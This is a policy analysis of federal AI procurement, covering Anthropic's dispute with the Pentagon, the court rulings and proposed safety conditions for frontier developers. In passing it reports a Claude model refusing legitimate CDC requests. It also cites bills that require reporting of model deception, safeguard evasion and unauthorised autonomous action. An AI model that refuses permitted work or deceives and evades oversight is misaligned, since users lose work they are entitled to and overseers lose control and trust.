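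Two other terms are closer to safety in the ordinary sense. The vendor must notify the government within seven days of any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. This duty was already in the March draft. The government can also test the model at any time, using its own methods.

GSA eased the rules on recorded steps. The March draft required vendors to explain why the system sent a request to one model instead of another, and to provide links and excerpts for the sources it used. Under the final clause, a summary of recorded steps is enough, and vendors do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk. The coalition had complained about these disclosures on behalf of contractors that cannot get the information from a developer. In the reported comments, no frontier developer said that it could not or would not provide the disclosures.

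Even if AI companies fully accepted these terms, that would be limited evidence that they would accept stricter safety conditions. The clause covers LLMs that a developer supplies to the government and the government data they handle. A requirement to test every new model before release, or to let an outside auditor inspect the company, could delay commercial products and expose more of the developer's work. The incident rule is also mainly about data security, so a model that behaved dangerously for a private customer would not trigger it unless the incident might also affect government data.

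The acceptance rate for Refresh 34 will probably be high, as it was for the Huawei ban and the vaccine clause, but it will be weak evidence of how AI developers responded. Most Schedule vendors do not sell LLMs, and the clause does not apply to contracts where LLM use is only internal or incidental, so accepting it requires almost nothing of them. Better evidence would be whether the vendors and resellers that offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accept the clause, and whether the same models remain on the Schedule afterwards. Any exceptions they negotiate would show which terms they objected to most.

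## Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms when others signed?

Anthropic refused because the terms would have ended its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the military use their models for lawful purposes generally, though OpenAI says its contract protects similar limits in other ways. The dispute is good evidence that a developer may risk government business over what a clause permits, but weaker evidence of how developers would respond to safety conditions, because this clause removed a developer's limits instead of adding a safety duty.

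### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of August 27, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

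The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had the highest cloud security authorizations for unclassified work, so compliance was not the obstacle. Anthropic had also loosened its usage policy, the rules customers accept, for military users, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had applied throughout. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans and could not see how the department used the model, so the bans depended entirely on the contract.

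In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

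Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

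Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic received them on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

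### Anthropic's two objections

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

Better models could therefore weaken the weapons objection, but they would probably strengthen the surveillance objection. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

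Both are content objections. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes threats but no offer of extra money, so nobody directly tested whether Anthropic would have sold the two uses at a higher price. But the company refused knowing it might lose the $200 million agreement and much more. It also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company only bargaining for a better price would have had less reason to do.

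Self-interest may have played a part. Anthropic presents itself as a developer that takes safety seriously, so it could have lost customers and employees by accepting the terms. In the entry model from the first section, the loss of control over its product (R) and the harm to its commercial business (C) were both reasons to refuse.

Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon on its existing terms, but the Pentagon excluded it. Most civilian agencies that had bought Claude cut off access or began to in late February and early March, until Lin blocked the government-wide ban on March 26. In October Anthropic agreed to a new discount for agencies through GSA. It would therefore be wrong to count Anthropic as a supplier that federal terms drove away, because the government ended the relationship, and only the Pentagon succeeded in doing so.

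### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it had three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits.

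OpenAI said it would protect these lines by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safety filters, and having security-cleared employees involved. The contract excerpts it published tie the military's use of the models to existing law and department policy. The excerpt on weapons bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It has not published the whole contract.

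The two companies thus relied on different protections. Anthropic wanted a flat contractual ban, although it had no way to enforce one. OpenAI accepted weaker wording on weapons but said it kept technical control, which might let it notice or block a forbidden use. Outsiders cannot tell how well that would work on classified systems. Amodei, who had just lost business to OpenAI, called its safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information later published.

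Less is known about the agreements with xAI and Google, neither of which has been published. According to press reports, xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly includes a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

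The seven companies that reached agreements in May for the Pentagon's classified networks presumably accepted some version of the same term, because Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract.

These signatures do not show why each company signed. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, some of them gave up nothing they wanted to keep. Others may have disliked the term but thought their protections adequate or the business too valuable to lose. The term mostly takes away a developer's say over its product and requires little new compliance work, so a company that accepted it might still resist an outside audit or a test before release.

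### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth presented the dispute as a question of who controls the military. In his February 27 post, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people. On this view, the law already limits surveillance and the use of weapons, and a supplier should not add its own limits.

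In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a more moderate version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects that commanders cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over some lawful uses.

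In a four-page memo on March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and wrote that it had asked for an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the department would need to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Having to call would seriously constrain a commander with minutes to act, although Anthropic was offering exceptions to make its limits more flexible.

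The claim about wartime interference was weaker. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

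The government then relied more on the possibility that Anthropic would train a future model to refuse certain military tasks. Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The department has good reason to replace an unreliable product, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its AI supplier. But unreliability is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic, as Hegseth's post did.

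### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each law has its own route for review. The courts considered largely the same facts but reached opposite results. The table draws on Lin's ruling and a law firm's note published by Mondaq.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
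| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She pointed to the language of the two social media posts and to Michael's email, sent a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a security risk, saying that a deal was close. The government was also still discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work. She saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage.

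The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

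In September the court's majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Claude might be built to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

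According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included the refusals at the health agency and an assertion by Anthropic that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin's ruling gives a very different reading of what may be the same incident. It says that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, that the record did not show why, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

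Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Other suppliers can draw different lessons from the rulings. Under Lin's reading, the government penalized Anthropic for arguing in public, so a company that quietly declined the term might have escaped the penalty. The majority's reading would allow the penalty even if the company never argued in public. The note published by Mondaq warns that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits on use can now count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt a government function.

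The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts but cannot enforce the broader measures that Lin blocked. A contractor has to remove Claude only after a contracting officer tells it to in writing. Even then, the ban applies to work on that contract and does not automatically extend to the contractor's other business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

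Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. The petition was still pending when he wrote.

### Google left Project Maven and came back

Google faced a similar choice in 2018 over Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyze military drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. Google finished the contract but said it would not seek a renewal. The company then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

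The objection at Google came from employees, so it falls mainly under harm to the commercial business (C). Google depended on engineers who could easily find other jobs, and the contract was tiny compared with its other revenue. The employees objected to the project itself, so Google had no disputed clause to bargain over. It lost the work and drew some criticism, but faced no other penalty.

Google's position did not last. It won a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract in 2022 and dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. That July it received a Pentagon AI agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and in December Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

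A company can therefore drop a content objection even if the government changes nothing. By 2025, Google had more competition for government work, and AI had become much more important to both the company and the military. It is unclear which of these mattered most. Google's return is a reason not to treat Anthropic's refusal as permanent, particularly the part that depends on what current models can do reliably.

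Employees also appear to have had less influence this time. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but both companies kept working with the Pentagon.

### How the penalty affects other suppliers

A penalty for refusing a term should make existing suppliers more likely to sign. It could also make newcomers less likely to enter, because they may later have to choose between accepting a term they find unacceptable and facing the same penalty.

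In another invented example, a developer makes a $50 million profit on federal work, but accepting a disputed term would cost it $200 million in lost customers and employees. A newcomer has to spend $20 million before it can sell to the government, and expects a one-in-five chance that the government will later demand the term.

| | No penalty for refusing | $500 million penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
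| Existing supplier, asked to accept the term | Refuses and gives up the $50 million | Signs and loses $150 million overall |
| Newcomer's expected result | Gain of $20 million, so it enters | Loss of $10 million, so it stays out |

Without a penalty, the newcomer spends $20 million to enter and expects to earn $40 million (80% of $50 million). With the penalty, it would still sign if the government demanded the term, so it faces a one-in-five chance of losing $150 million, which lowers its expected profit by $30 million.

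The penalty Anthropic faced was potentially large because it could reach well beyond federal sales. Anthropic forecast in a lawsuit that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The government did not rebut this forecast. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

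The dispute also burdened companies that had no part in it. Four technology trade associations described the effects on their members in a friend-of-the-court brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Some members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. The department had given itself 180 days to remove it, but was asking contractors to begin within days or weeks. A company that had used Claude to write software might not know which parts of the code came from it.

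The associations warned in their brief that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government sales were worth the risk. But the associations wanted the court to overturn the designation, and the brief does not name a company that had stopped selling to the government. It describes contractors spending time and money to remove Claude so they could keep their defense work. For existing suppliers, this fits the earlier pattern with the Huawei ban and the vaccine clause, which most companies accepted despite their objections.

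The timing of the other AI agreements is only weak evidence that the penalty made companies sign. OpenAI announced its deal the same day Hegseth announced the designation, and xAI reportedly accepted the term earlier. Google and the companies in the May group had seen what happened to Anthropic, but several of them had been expanding their defense business for years. Nobody has shown that any of them would have refused without the threat.

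Evidence from investors is mixed. Anthropic told the court that investors had raised concerns. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation had damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from a group that includes Omidyar Network and several socially minded investment firms, which are not typical technology investors.

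The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin attributed the rise to her injunction, which had restored the earlier situation. But the second designation remained in force throughout, so investors apparently did not think that losing the Pentagon alone would ruin the company. They may have thought differently about a ban covering its dealings with every military contractor.

A penalty could also change what developers do before they negotiate. In an October 20 brief, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" invites a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that expects this may write fewer limits into its usage policy or leave them out of its government products. It would then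 have no reason to refuse the government's terms, and its acceptance would look like evidence that the clause had deterred nobody.

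## Would frontier AI developers accept safety conditions on government work?

Frontier developers would probably accept contract terms on safety frameworks, testing, incident reports and audits, because they already do most of this voluntarily or under state law and complying would add little burden. They would probably refuse to hand over their model weights or to let the government decide when they can release a commercial product. Federal sales are too small a share of their revenue to make them accept these terms.

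### What lawmakers and agencies have proposed

Section 5 of the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require a reporting clause in every Pentagon contract for a frontier model. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill in June. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to infiltrate the company, poisoned training data or a compromised supply chain. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action.

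The clause would cover any model the contractor develops, trains or hosts, even one it does not sell to the Pentagon. If an unreleased research model became much better at hacking, the developer might therefore have to tell the Pentagon within a week.

The same bill would bar the Defense Department from using AI to choose nuclear targets, from most AI analysis of individual Americans inside the country, and from most autonomous weapons. These limits resemble the two that Anthropic refused to give up, but Congress would impose them on the buyer. A developer could then accept an "any lawful use" term without permitting those uses, because they would no longer be lawful.

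On September 29 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a second bill, S. 5601, on the security of the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes wider AI regulation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The model-use criterion brings in integrators, which build products on other companies' models.

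These suppliers would have to describe their staff vetting, access controls and protection of model weights in every bid, certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, though Banks told Fox that he had worked on similar language for the annual defense bill.

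Other lawmakers want the Pentagon to issue only voluntary guidance on insider threats, as proposed in an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. The House version of the defense bill would also limit which acquisition clauses apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Congress could therefore add a clause for AI developers while cutting clauses for commercial sellers generally.

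The executive branch has mostly preferred voluntary safety measures. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, asks developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the models to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from AI developers, serve as independent assessors, because the National Security Agency would otherwise both set the standard and judge which models meet it.

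The administration has, however, already imposed binding conditions on political neutrality. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the White House budget office told agencies in a memo to treat compliance with its neutrality rules as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. The Pentagon issued contract templates for those rules on October 20. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask for information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, and that vendors have 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output. Officials could use much the same paperwork to ask for evidence of safety.

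### Safety frameworks and government tests

In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published one by the end of 2025. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish one if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model above a set amount of computing power. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

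A federal clause requiring a published framework would therefore add almost no work for these companies. It could add liability, because a company that falsely certified that it followed its framework might face a False Claims Act suit. The added burden would be greater if the contract held the developer to the version in force at signing, since California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

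Some frontier developers have also agreed to government testing voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the Commerce Department. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that allow NIST to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

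A clause would make this cooperation mandatory and extend it to developers that had not volunteered. The main drawback would be delay. Testing alongside a developer's own final checks adds little time, but a test that starts only when the model is ready could hold up the release. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers in the 30-day review may also face more probing questions about a model's design and training data.

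Some lawyers and reporters doubt that the review will stay voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asks whether officials might use it to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. TechTarget (2026) raises the same doubt about vendors that work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. If they are right, a formal clause would change less than it seems to, and developers would at least know what they had agreed to.

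### Incident reports

Developers already have to report some incidents, but the rules define "incident" differently. The table compares three existing rules with three bills. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes the last bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
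|---|---|---|---|
| California law | Frontier developers | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |
| GSA AI clause | Vendors of large language models | Security incidents that may affect government data | 72 hours |
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Pentagon suppliers of frontier models | Thefts, attempted thefts, vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior | 72 hours or 7 days |
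| S. 5601 (Banks and Gillibrand) | Pentagon AI suppliers with at least $100 million in contracts | Security practices, incidents and acute risks | 72 hours for acute risks; certification every 90 days |
| Moran's bill | Developers of models the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents | 7 days |

Frontier developers therefore already need staff who can detect an incident, assess it and report it to a regulator within days. The two Senate bills would mainly expand the kinds of incident they must report. California requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas Gillibrand's June bill would require one when there is credible evidence of an attempted theft.

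Who receives the reports could also matter. A California developer reports to a state emergency office that buys nothing from it, but a Pentagon supplier would be reporting its model's deceptive behavior to its customer. Section 5 of the June bill requires the Pentagon to protect trade secrets but has no provision stopping officials from using a report against the company that filed it. The D.C. Circuit accepted past refusals by Claude as part of the case for excluding Anthropic, so a supplier has good reason to fear that it could lose business by reporting candidly. Developers may therefore sign the clause but interpret "materially concerning" narrowly.

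The 90-day certifications are another source of liability. A supplier would sign about eight over a two-year agreement, and a whistleblower could later claim that any of them was false.

Industry groups have supported a less strict way to exchange the same information. The Software & Information Industry Association backs a separate bill that would give AI companies antitrust protection when they share information on cyber threats, weapons risks and loss of control, according to Capitol Releases. Its support suggests that the industry's main concern is how others might use the information.

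Moran's bill would apply to developers whether or not they sold to the government. If Congress passed it, a developer could no longer avoid most of this reporting by refusing a Pentagon contract, and would find a similar contract clause much easier to accept.

### Outside audits

A year ago, an outside audit would have added the most new work of the six conditions. Then, on September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

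The companies have since told the White House that they would set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and that the board committees would meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December 4. It is too early to know whether the audits will be thorough.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board. A contract clause could let the buyer approve the auditor, read the report and withhold payment until the company fixes any problems the auditor found. Those powers would be new, and developers would probably bargain hard over auditor approval and access to the report.

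Developers would find it awkward to reject audits in principle. The signatories of the AI accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) call its controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and accept that putting them into law may make sense. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. A developer without an auditor may therefore face legal risk even if no contract requires an audit.

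### Model weights and approval before release

The remaining conditions go much further than anything developers do now. Whoever has a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and remove many of its safeguards. S. 5601 would require suppliers to disclose who has access to the weights, but not to hand them over. Under Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", agencies must, where practicable, avoid requiring disclosure of weights.

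Copies of some models already run on classified government systems that the developer cannot reach, as the California court found for Claude. Developers accept this because the customer can use the model but has no general right to study or copy it. A condition giving government researchers that right would put a developer's most valuable asset at risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

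Less intrusive kinds of access are possible. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving CAISI's testers versions of Claude with the safeguards removed, so the testers could study the model's capabilities without taking its weights. A clause requiring this kind of access, along with test results and documentation, would mostly formalize what the leading developers have been willing to do.

Commercial products have no voluntary equivalent of government approval before release. The June order rules out using its review program to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to a passage quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

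A buyer can reasonably insist on approving the version it installs, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers already did so with Claude. It would be very different to bar federal suppliers from selling a new model to anyone until the government approved it, because a rival that did no federal business could then release its own model first.

### Who signed Europe's code of practice

The nearest comparison is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which is separate from the chapters on transparency and copyright, applies only to the most capable models and contains versions of several conditions now under discussion in Washington. Developers must write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office, give the office a report on each new model, and generally have independent outside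 evaluators test the model. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a five-day limit for the theft of model weights.

| Company | Response | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all chapters | Broad support, with some reservations |
| Google | Signed all chapters | Wanted European access to its tools, but feared slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
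| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright terms overreach |
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

xAI accepted the code's safety chapter and rejected the rest, so safety duties were evidently not its main obstacle. Google signed the code despite having complaints like those of the suppliers in earlier sections. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected to the code as a whole, so his view of the safety chapter alone is unclear. Meta has since signed the White House accord, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a significant positive step.

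The comparison probably overstates how readily developers would accept the same terms in a federal contract, because a developer that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the EU's AI Act and show how it does so. Signing the code gives developers a simpler way to show compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that turns down a federal contract normally loses only the contract.

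Meta's refusal to sign the European code does not show whether it would accept similar conditions on American government work. The code was optional, so Meta was able to decline it without leaving the European market. If an American agency made a similar code a condition of purchase, Meta would have to choose between signing and giving up those sales.

### The value of a Pentagon contract to a developer

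Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company reported a revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of its annual revenue. If its revenue were four times as high, the share would be below 0.2%.

With such a small share of revenue at stake, a developer would lose little by refusing, but the fixed costs of compliance are also small for a company of this size. Suppose a developer with $14 billion in revenue has to hire 20 specialists at $250,000 each to meet a set of safety conditions. The staffing cost and the 30% margin below are invented.

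| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Pentagon sales at the ceiling | $100 million |
| Profit before compliance, at a 30% margin | $30 million |
| Cost of the specialists | $5 million |
| Profit after compliance | $25 million |

The developer would make $25 million by signing. The specialists would cost it $5 million, which is less than 0.04% of its total revenue and should not deter it.

Damage to the commercial business could outweigh the developer's profit on the Pentagon work. At the same margin, losing $83 million in other sales, or 0.6% of revenue, would cancel that $25 million profit. If a new model would add 10% to the company's sales, about $3.8 million a day, a safety condition that delayed its release by 22 days would have the same effect. A 30-day delay would cost $115 million in sales, more than Anthropic's agreement could bring in over a year.

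The 30 days in the June order is a maximum and counts toward release to trusted partners, so the delay to a commercial launch could be much shorter. The calculation still shows why developers should care much more about testing deadlines than about the cost of reporting.

A developer that refused would also lose more than the contract itself. A developer left out of the Pentagon's May agreements on classified networks, which covered eight companies by Vincent's count, may find it harder to win later military work. Federal approval can reassure banks, hospitals and other cautious customers. Developers' $1 offers to civilian agencies suggest they count on such later benefits.

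A developer could also sign because it fears a penalty like the one Anthropic faced, but its signature would then be weak evidence that it found the condition reasonable.

### Would they walk away?

The argument that safety conditions would drive developers away extends the Section 809 Panel's view that contract clauses deter companies through their combined effect. Each condition may be tolerable on its own, but together they add certifications, liability and delay to business worth less than 1% of revenue. Technology associations gave a similar warning in the Anthropic case, as did Palantir in its comments to GSA. The House provision on commercial clauses reflects the same concern about burdening commercial sellers.

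This argument is strongest for conditions that cover the whole company. A separate federal unit would not help a developer much, because a condition on the release date of a model it sells to everyone would affect all its customers, and an audit of its training methods would be hard to limit to federal work. Developers would also have a reason to discuss terms with each other, because if several refused the same term, the government would have few other suppliers of equally capable models.

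Banks and Gillibrand are in effect assuming that suppliers will sign, since their plan would fail if the main ones left. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", and Banks said his bill would give the Pentagon the visibility to stop insider threats. The Vanguard USA's account of S. 5601 quotes both sponsors but no AI company, so it doesn't show how suppliers have received the bill.

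The agreements companies have signed offer better support for the sponsors' bet. Six leading AI companies promised outside audits when no contract required them, and most of the main developers accepted Europe's safety chapter. Existing suppliers have also tended to sign clauses they disliked, such as the Huawei ban and the vaccine mandate. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an accord without penalties is easy to sign, but it makes a general boycott over reporting or auditing unlikely.

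### A forecast by condition and type of firm

The percentages below are rough judgments and are not based on a model. Each is the chance that at least four of the five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) would sign a major federal contract containing the given condition and no other disputed term.

| Condition | Frontier developers | Cloud resellers | Integrators | Small and open-weight developers |
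|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Sign (95%) | Sign | Sign, relying on the developer's framework | Mostly sign |
| Incident reports | Sign after bargaining over scope (90%) | Sign | Sign, but seek protection from liability | Report breaches; resist reporting misuse by others |
| Government testing before release | Sign if there is a firm time limit (85%) | Sign | Sign if the developer takes part | Mixed |
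| Outside audit | Sign if they can choose the auditor (80%) | Sign | Sign if it covers only their own systems | Many small firms stay out |
| Weights handed over for study | Refuse (10%) | Cannot agree without the developer | Cannot agree without the developer | Open-weight firms accept; others refuse |
| Government approval of every commercial release | Refuse (10%) | Refuse for their own models | Accept, but face delays | Mostly refuse |

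Developers would be less likely to accept a contract that combined the first four conditions than one with any of them alone. The chance is perhaps 70%. The estimates for testing and audits depend heavily on the details. An open-ended government test could lower the 85% estimate to below 50%, as could an auditor that the Pentagon chose and that reported directly to it.

Anthropic would probably be among the first to accept a condition that added safety measures, but a new clause would not by itself end its exclusion from Pentagon work. Meta and xAI seem most likely to object, given their responses in Europe, though xAI's objections there were mostly about copyright and transparency.

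Cloud resellers such as Amazon and Microsoft would have the least trouble accepting safety conditions. They already have large compliance departments, sell to many agencies and handle security certification for the models they host. Most of the conditions would apply to the companies whose models they offer. The resellers' own risk is having to remove a model from their government catalogue if its developer refuses a term.

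Integrators would probably complain the most, as they did about the GSA AI clause. S. 5601 could require a company like Palantir to report on the security of models it did not train. Most integrators would sign contracts with such conditions if the developer agreed to supply the information and the government limited integrators' liability for the developer's mistakes. If a developer refused to cooperate, an integrator could switch models more easily than it could give up its federal business.

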